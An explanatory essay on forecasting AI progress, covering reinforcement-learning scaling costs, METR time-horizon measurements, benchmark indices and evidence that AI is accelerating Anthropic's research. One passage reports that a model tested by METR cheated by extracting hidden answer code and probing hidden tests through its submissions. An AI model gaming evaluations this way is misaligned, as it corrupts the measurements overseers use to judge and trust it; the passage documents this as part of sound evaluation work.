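| Reinforcement learning | About 33% | About 66% |

Each tenfold increase in the computing power used for reinforcement learning adds roughly half as many points as a tenfold increase in the computing power used for inference. Matching the gain from 100 times more inference therefore takes about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord explains that companies could afford such increases because they started from almost nothing, and that further ones will soon be impractical. Most later gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which requires more inference. A company pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time someone uses the model.

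In February 2026 Ord thought companies could increase reinforcement learning about tenfold before it cost as much as pre-training, and then perhaps tenfold again. He therefore expected only a bit of slowdown in 2026 and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He guessed that growing computing power would matter about half as much to progress as it had since 2020, which does not imply that progress will be half as fast. He also allowed that researchers may find a new way to use computing power once the current ones run out, as chipmakers repeatedly did.

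An early-2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, applies a similar argument to the length of tasks that AI can do. Its best guess is that the doubling time will lengthen from about 3.5 months back to seven by 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of spending. But two years at the faster pace would still leave AI able to do tasks about ten times as long as it could have under the older trend, so someone who correctly predicts a slowdown could still be surprised by how good the models have become.

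Epoch AI replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). It agrees that reinforcement learning helps largely by letting models benefit from longer reasoning, but it doubts that the cost of that reasoning will persist. For a fixed level of ability, the cost falls roughly five- to tenfold a year, because chips improve and developers train smaller models on the outputs of larger ones and train models to reason more concisely. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at about a third of the total cost. If costs fell tenfold a year, a job that costs $50,000 when AI can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

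Epoch also considers the 10,000 figure weakly supported. OpenAI removed the numbers from the computing-power axis of its charts, there are few data points, and o1 was an early attempt. In smaller experiments, one method of reinforcement learning improved scores more than twice as fast as another for the same increase in computing power. Epoch also cites the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that what matters is how the cost compares with paying a human for the same task. A $1,000 agent is cheap compared with a month of a specialist's time, even though it is expensive compared with last year's agents.

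These replies weaken the claim that AI will stay expensive more than the claim that progress at the frontier will slow. The price of last year's abilities can collapse even while each new ability costs more than the one before. Epoch acknowledges that its estimate may overstate the fall in costs because it relies on benchmarks, where small models trained to imitate larger ones do unusually well.

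The models of November 2026 give some support to both sides. Mowshowitz reports that on the Artificial Analysis index, another score pooled from many tests, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led only at its most expensive setting, and that one setting lower, the leading models were tied. The lead therefore came from extra inference, as Ord would expect. Yet on most of the charts OpenAI published with GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's new models reached any given score at a far lower price than Anthropic's. This fits Epoch's reply, although OpenAI chose which charts to show.

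Ord's forecast of a slowdown in 2027 can't be tested yet. He warned that benchmarks might miss it, because a company can raise its score on a test that ignores cost by spending more on each answer. Users would notice the slowdown first as higher prices and tighter limits. Like METR, he also warned that scores may overstate progress on work whose results are hard to check. He could be wrong about 2027 if AI speeds up AI research enough to make up for the weaker returns. Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger than it is to sustain itself.

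AI companies could run short of money before additional computing power stops being useful. In his November essay, Marcus cites a report that one family of Claude models cost $10 billion to develop, and argues that price competition leaves little room for profit. He points to falling share prices, with Nvidia down 29% in six months, and to lenders who no longer want AI debt. If investors withdrew, companies would have to slow the growth of computing power even if it were still improving their models. But a fall in share prices does not by itself cut budgets, and by Marcus's own figures investors might still value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. He has warned since August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, and he admits that the high valuations lasted much longer than he expected.

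## Is the length of task that AI can do growing exponentially?

Forecasters who expect AI to keep improving fast and those who expect a slowdown both cite METR's time horizon. Unlike a test score, which cannot rise above 100%, the horizon can in principle keep growing as long as models improve. It grew roughly exponentially until early 2026, doubling at fairly regular intervals. Most of METR's tasks are now too easy for the best models, so the measurements no longer show clearly whether growth has continued, slowed or sped up.

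### From tasks to a trend

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can score as passed or failed, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The current suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 of them. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours.
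2. Skilled people, with about five years of relevant experience on average, do the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.
3. METR gives a model tools and runs it about six times on each task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% horizon.
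5. METR plots the horizons of the best models against their release dates, with the horizons on a logarithmic scale, and draws a straight line through them. A straight line on such a scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time.

The horizon measures how hard tasks are, not how long an AI works on them. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

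### A worked example

The curve in the fourth step has this formula:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the part inside the brackets is zero and that chance is one half. METR chooses the values of h and β that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely.

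Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. METR measured both on its older suite. We can calculate β from these two horizons. The odds of success are even at 50% and four to one at 80%, so β × (log₂ 289 − log₂ 27) must equal the natural logarithm of 4. This simplifies to β × 3.42 = 1.386, so β is about 0.41. Each doubling of task length therefore divides the odds of success by about 1.5.

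With these values, Opus 4.5 has about a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour one. A person who gave it only hour-long tasks would see it fail more than a quarter of the time, even though its horizon is nearly five hours.

The actual success rates did not fall steadily with task length, as the curve does. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, the model solved a quarter of the tasks between two and four hours long but about half of those between four and 16 hours. The curve gives a 57% success rate for a three-hour task. The mismatch is partly due to the small number of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 were competing.

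METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In notes on the measure's limits (METR, 2026), one of its main authors had no idea whether the model's true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The researcher also sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous record.

### Three doubling times

In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and measured 14 models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives the results, of which these are a selection:

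| Model | Released | Old suite | New suite (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 min | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 min | 60 min (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 min | 121 min (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 min | 214 min (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 320 min (170–729) |

Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with a horizon of about 12 hours on the new suite.

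People quote doubling times of seven months, four months and 89 days for this series. All three are correct descriptions of METR's data up to the end of 2025, but they start in different years:

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
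| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The seven-month figure goes back to GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. METR reused the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of running those models on the new suite, so the two suites agree in the first row partly because they share data. The four-month figure starts with GPT-4. The 89-day figure covers the shortest period and the fewest models, and METR gives no confidence interval for it.

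Some of the difference between the suites comes from the tasks themselves. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both suites. If one model's horizon was twice another's on the old suite, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on the new one. This effect alone would shorten a doubling time of 165 days to about 137, which is most of the drop to 131. Its size is uncertain because the comparison includes only seven models. This effect also can't explain why growth has been faster since 2024 than since 2019, because the old suite shows that too.

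The choice of doubling time soon matters a lot. Suppose the best horizon was exactly 12 hours in February 2026. METR counts a month of work as 167 hours.

| Doubling time | Horizon ten months later | Reaches a month of work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 32 hours | Spring 2028 |
| 4 months | 68 hours | May 2027 |
| 89 days | About 130 hours | January 2027 |

In March 2025, METR extrapolated the trend of task length doubling every seven months and expected AI to do month-long tasks in about 2030. Even the slowest trend, if extended from Opus 4.6, now reaches month-long tasks about two years sooner, because task length doubled faster than every seven months in the meantime.

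### Does the curve bend?

Nothing grows exponentially forever, and the early part of an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, looks much like an exponential. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a sigmoid to the models that set records for task length in METR's data, up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released on 19 November 2025. On the fitted curve, task length in hours grows fastest at the inflection point, 6 June 2025, and more slowly after that. METR had also tried a sigmoid, but its inflection point was far in the future.

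Later models showed that the simple sigmoid was wrong. A sigmoid's inflection point is halfway to its ceiling, and the fitted curve's was in June 2025. The best models on either side of that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes on the old suite, so the curve should level off at roughly 200 minutes. Opus 4.5, released the same month as the last model in the data, reached 289 minutes, but its confidence interval included 200, so that result alone didn't rule out the curve. Within three months of that last data point, Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates for it is a little over five hours. The difference between the old and new suites is too small to explain that gap.

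The sigmoid went wrong largely because of how Ge and colleagues fitted it. They minimised the squared error in minutes, so missing GPT-4's five-minute horizon by five minutes counted the same as missing GPT-5's 138-minute horizon by five. The models of 2025 therefore determined almost the whole curve, and over those few months the horizon happened to rise by a fairly steady number of minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of 10% counts the same for an early model as for a late one. By their own measure, Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, but they acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because METR was not trying to minimise errors in minutes.

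Their second model is harder to dismiss. It treats an AI's time horizon as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the reasoning that developers began to train into models in late 2024, each following its own sigmoid. They estimate that the base model passed its inflection point in November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off. Opus 4.6 came too early to test that prediction, and METR has had trouble measuring the later models that could.

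Ge and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified case, the product of several sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points first grows exponentially, then more slowly as each sigmoid levels off, and finally stops growing. Growth in this case can only slow down, whereas METR's series sped up after 2024. The model Ge and colleagues fitted to the data can allow for this speedup, because in it reasoning contributes nothing until the first reasoning models appear.

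If Ge and colleagues are right about the mechanism, exponential growth will continue only while developers keep finding new sources of improvement to replace the ones that run out. Ord makes a similar argument about reinforcement learning. We can't tell from the horizon data whether developers will find another source, and Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the technology. They also think continued exponential growth is plausible.

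METR objects to fitting sigmoids before growth has visibly slowed, because small differences in the data then lead to very different ceilings. The June 2025 inflection point is an example. The same problem limits how strongly the data can support an exponential. METR showed in 2025 that an exponential fits much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, but this doesn't rule out a curve that departs from the exponential later. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis on LessWrong, makes the same point.

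The horizon could also grow faster than exponentially, and at some point it must if developers ever build an AI that can do any task a person can, because that AI's horizon would have no limit. The METR researcher accepts this argument but says there is little data on how strong the effect would be. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, changing this one assumption can move the arrival of an automated coder, an AI that can fully automate coding, from 2028 to 2050.

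### Hours are not a scale of ability

The word "exponential" describes growth in hours, which are only one way to measure a model's ability. METR's formula represents that ability as log₂ h, which rises by one with every doubling of h, so plotting log₂ h would show the same results as linear progress.

Earthquakes can also be described by either magnitude or energy. Each step of one in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so a steady rise in magnitude is an exponential rise in energy. Energy is the physical quantity in this case, but nobody has found an equivalent for AI capability, so nobody can say that hours are the right scale rather than their logarithm.

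Measuring capability in hours gives strange results. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If capability were proportional to the horizon, Anthropic would have made more progress in under three months than everyone had made from the first computers to Opus 4.5.

The exponential growth may also come partly from measuring tasks by how long they take people. A problem that is only somewhat harder can take a person many times as long, for instance when a routine fix becomes a week of searching for the cause. If human working time rises exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves steadily will show exponential growth in its horizon. *How to game the METR plot* makes the related criticism that the horizon may add little to what a plain accuracy score would show.

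This objection does not affect forecasts of when AI will complete month-long tasks. Relabelling the axis moves the trend line and the threshold together, so they still cross on the same date. It does affect claims that AI becomes several times more capable every year, comparisons of the size of two jumps, and guesses about the value of AI at work. According to the METR researcher, doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. Even if an agent needs help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

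The length of the horizon also depends heavily on the kind of work. METR found horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen and operating it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. When METR compared nine benchmarks, including ones for robotics and self-driving, it found that horizons for most kinds of work had grown at rates similar to the original seven-month doubling. Growth rates therefore vary less between fields than the horizons themselves. There are exceptions even within software. On a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, and a model's chance of success, and the METR researcher doesn't know why.

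### Running out of tasks

Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR has timed people on just five of those and estimated the length of the others. The trends imply horizons of 32 or 68 hours for December 2026, but no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) called the enlarged task suite "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer.

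When a model passes most of the available tasks, its horizon depends more on how METR analyses the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains a mistake that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. The fitting procedure had penalised steep curves, and a curve that is too shallow overestimates the task length at which a strong model's success rate falls to 50%. The correction reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the doubling times in METR's January table do not.

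Under the corrected method, a model's 50% horizon can still fall when its results improve. Opus 4.6 failed a few very easy tasks. When METR's analyst changed its results to show success on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours. The method uses a single slope to describe the whole curve, so failures on easy tasks make the slope shallower and keep the curve above 50% further into the long tasks, where there are few results to constrain it. This may help explain why, as a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed, Opus 4.6 was far ahead of expectations at 50% but close to the existing trend at 80%.

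The analyst tried several other reasonable choices, and most of them lowered the result for Opus 4.6:

| How METR calculated it | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Without tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Both changes | 5 h 20 min |

The public tasks have a large effect on the time horizon because of a handful of research-engineering problems. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one of these, which Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the high scores were genuine, but a few tasks can still move the time horizon by hours.

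The adjustment for task lengths corrects for errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans. About 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. Some tasks look very long only because their length was overestimated, so the longest tasks in the suite are probably shorter than METR's figures. This inflates the horizons of the best models and barely affects those of older models, which makes growth look faster than it was. METR's analyst considers the size of the adjustment very uncertain.

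By a rough calculation, task length doubled 7.7 times in the 1,059 days between GPT-4 (3.5 minutes, March 2023) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours), or once every 138 days. Using the lowest figure in the table instead, it doubled once every 163 days. The growth rate is uncertain, but task length still grows substantially under any of these choices.

The evidence is much weaker over shorter periods. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, yet *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR* points out that the confidence intervals for their time horizons overlap substantially, even though the later model was obviously better. If 15 months of clear progress can be hard to detect in the measured horizon, a slowdown could also go undetected for more than a year.

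Cheating has made the measurements still less certain. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than it had for any other public model run with the same basic agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it put code into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

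| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the reliable range |

Starting from 12 hours in February, the horizon would have reached 19 hours by late June if it doubled every seven months, and 27 if it doubled every four. The first estimate would mean no progress since Opus 4.6, although its interval includes both trends. The second would mean that the horizon had doubled about every eight weeks. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for measuring whether the model did the work, but it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly.

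METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It used other test scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. This was a sensible way to assess the model, but the result cannot be evidence for the trend, because METR used the trend to interpret the result.

In late October 2026, METR's home page listed an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 from September but no task suite newer than Time Horizon 1.1. Longer tasks are expensive to build, since a person needs nearly two working weeks to attempt a 68-hour task once. Measuring higher reliability would also be expensive, because the METR researcher estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

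For tasks longer than a few weeks, it is unclear what METR should measure. Most month-long projects involve working with other people, but every task in the suite is self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can finish a three-year project with regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do so alone. The METR researcher says there is no right answer, because METR has no tasks in which an AI and a person work together over several exchanges.

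## Has progress sped up, and is AI the cause?

METR has too few hard tasks to show whether progress changed pace in 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, which both pool many benchmarks, provide better evidence. The AECI also covers models Anthropic has not released. On the ECI, progress sped up when reasoning models appeared in late 2024. On the AECI, Anthropic's progress sped up again from about October 2025, and METR thinks most of that speedup now comes from AI's help with research. The earlier speedup is well established, at least for programming and mathematics. People dispute the size of the later one and how much AI contributed to it.

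### One scale for many benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the ECI. It resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope sets how quickly scores rise with ability. It is steeper when a benchmark's questions are all about equally hard than when they range from easy to hard.

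Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They then used a program to find the combination of model abilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes that best reproduced those scores. As with temperature scales, the zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

The table below applies the formula to three invented benchmarks, each with a slope of 4, using the abilities Ho and colleagues estimated.

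| Invented benchmark | GPT-4 (ability 1.60) | GPT-4.5 (2.09) | GPT-5 (2.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (difficulty 0.5) | 99% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| Medium (difficulty 2.0) | 17% | 59% | 93% |
| Hard (difficulty 3.2) | Under 1% | 1% | 10% |

The easy test can't be used to rank the three models, and GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 do about equally badly on the hard one. If a later model takes only the hard test and scores 50%, its ability must be 3.2, which is 1.6 units above GPT-4's. This comparison works even if GPT-4 never took the hard test, because other models, such as GPT-5, took both the medium test and the hard one.

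The program does not use release dates, yet its estimates of the best models' abilities rise in a fairly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The abilities also predict METR's time horizons fairly well. In the relation that Ho and colleagues fitted, a year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the horizon doubles about every four months. Epoch AI publishes the ECI on a scale with larger numbers, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The same pace is roughly 15 points a year on that scale.

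A single number doesn't show how models differ across tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. A company can therefore gain points by concentrating on the kinds of task the index contains.

### A faster pace since late 2024

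Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) tested for a change of pace on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on the coding benchmark WeirdML. It fitted eight curves to each measure, ranging from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a specific date. It then fitted each curve to only the earlier data and checked how well it predicted the results of models from the next six months. This is a harder test than fitting a curve to all the data, because a flexible curve can match the past closely and still predict badly.

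On three of the four measures, two separate straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate. It also could not tell whether progress had sped up once and then kept a steady pace or was still speeding up.

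Scores on WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted them best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not concentrated their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may be why the gains did not carry over. Epoch could also easily have missed a change, because it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models.

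The three measures that accelerated all focus heavily on programming and mathematics, and Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results are harder to check. Epoch also does not attribute the acceleration to AI. Developers turned to reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at about that time, which could explain it.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. They had not expected a large acceleration. METR explains that research has diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growing computing power, so a company could speed up markedly only if some other input grew substantially.

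Mowshowitz reproduces METR's summary of the data, which included:

- benchmark scores and AECI values for internal models, with sample tasks;
- past improvements in the efficiency of pre-training and reinforcement learning;
- the computing power that Anthropic used for several kinds of training;
- headcount, and which employees had contributed which advances;
- amounts of code, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much employees think AI helps them.

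METR also held about 15 interviews and met often with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive, and METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, though their scores were available. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), these included scores for three models codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

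The main published result is that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* (Chan and Huamani) quotes METR as saying that the company appears to have made as much progress in a year as "between October 2023 and October 2025". After some disagreement, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. This range is wider than the 95% interval because it also covers doubts about the index.

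METR is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's training compute was growing, but no faster than before. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI contributes about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without its help Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a breakthrough may have set off the acceleration, but that none of them explains why it has lasted.

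METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The AECI scores are public, so critics can dispute the 1.9 in detail by fitting a different line to them. But Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking that AI is behind most of the present acceleration, so critics cannot dispute the 80% in the same detail. Cotra works at METR but did not see the unredacted version.

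METR also says its estimate may be too low, because some growth rates had recently risen further and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

### Anthropic's own figures

Anthropic had already published estimates in its system cards, the technical documents that accompany new models. The various figures are:

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
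| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5x |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | About 1.7x |
| METR, AECI with newer unreleased models | 1.9x (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2x (1.3–3) |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4x |
| METR, lowest and highest result across methods | 1.1x and 2.9x |

The system cards are more consistent with METR's figure than they seem. "At least 1.5x" is a lower limit, and Infobae reports that METR attributes its higher figure to adding models trained since the Haiku estimate. This is still weak confirmation, since METR and the Haiku card used the same index and mostly the same models. The last two rows of the table, from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), show how much the answer depends on which models and benchmarks are counted.

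Anthropic's August risk report, its regular assessment of the dangers its models pose, contains a bigger discrepancy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2", while the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but readers could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

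The factor of two matters because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will adopt as models become more dangerous. As Cotra summarises it, the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is met when progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In November, Anthropic said in the papers for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, though Cotra thinks it already has.

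Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace and its position on the threshold, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### A new pace, a jump or a catch-up

A trend line can get steeper because progress is faster or because one unusually good model pulls it up. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at released models can argue that capabilities jumped with Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Anthropic's earlier figures fit that argument. The company fitted a straight line to eight of its models up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 AECI points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the line, or about five months' progress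 at that rate. The later Opus 4.7 scored only one point above it.

Mythos's size could explain such a jump. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new tier of Claude models, larger than Opus. If Anthropic got the improvement by spending unusually heavily on one model, progress might slow towards the old pace with later models. The essay also suggests that Anthropic might tune its models to its internal benchmarks, which would make the jump look larger on the AECI than on Epoch's index.

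The unreleased models' scores kept rising quickly after Mythos, which is evidence against the idea that there was only a jump. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matches the scores well. But there are few models to go on, and dprkay thinks two of the unreleased ones are other versions of public models, because they share dates with them and score only 1.6 or 1.7 points higher.

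The two explanations imply different gains over the next year. METR's new trend is about 29 points a year, roughly double the old rate of about 15. If Mythos was a single leap, the company should gain about 15 points by October 2027. If the pace has doubled, it should gain about 29. dprkay's version implies a gain between the two. Three or four new models might be enough to tell the first two possibilities apart.

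Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. A company that starts behind can improve quickly by adopting its rivals' methods, and slow growth in the early years makes any later growth look like a large acceleration. METR lists Anthropic's unusually slow growth in 2023–2025 among the reasons its estimate may be too high. Ho and colleagues' ability estimates give some support to the catch-up explanation. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, scored 2.26, about the same as OpenAI's o1 from December 2024. OpenAI's o3, released a month before Opus 4, scored 2.51. The frontier as a whole takes between five and six months to advance that far. Part of the gap may reflect Anthropic's concentration on code, which an index with image tasks undervalues.

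Catching up would also explain why METR's estimate falls to 1.4x when it includes models from other companies. At that rate, Anthropic's progress over the past year would have taken about 17 months at its earlier pace, instead of 23. OpenAI has models of similar strength but measured only a small speed-up in its own progress. If AI's help were the main cause of Anthropic's speed-up, it should have had a comparable effect at OpenAI, unless OpenAI uses its models less in research or measures progress differently.

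Revenue figures have a similar weakness. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies he counted grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the total would have grown faster even if neither company's growth had sped up.

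### More computers for research

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but laboratories also use compute to test ideas before training a large model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this experimental compute accounts for much of what METR attributes to AI. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. Once he counts this experimental compute, AI's share of the acceleration drops from 80% to under half.

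He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

"Software progress" here means better algorithms and training methods, and "labour" includes work by AI. If labour and research compute both become 2.5 times as large, software progress becomes 2.5 times as fast. If only labour grew by that much, software progress would be 2.5^0.55, or about 1.66, times as fast. The extra labour alone therefore accounts for only 0.66 of the additional 1.5, or 44%.

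This is a good objection to the 80%, but Tadepalli infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives. METR's published finding covers only training compute, so it neither supports nor contradicts this inference. If Anthropic provided more computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI also indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. The distinction between AI's direct effect and the effect of more computers still matters for a forecast, because a company has to buy or rent chips and can't multiply them as easily as copies of a program.

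### How much faster are the researchers?

Doubling a company's overall progress would require a much larger increase in its researchers' output. Cotra works backwards in three steps to estimate how large.

Cotra begins with the two sources of better models, more training compute and better algorithms. If each accounted for half of the old growth and training compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double total growth. If algorithms accounted for two-thirds, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain, she uses a range of two to three times.

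Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally and that research compute gives no extra help. If so, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in algorithmic progress, which means that two to three times faster progress requires four to nine times as much labour.

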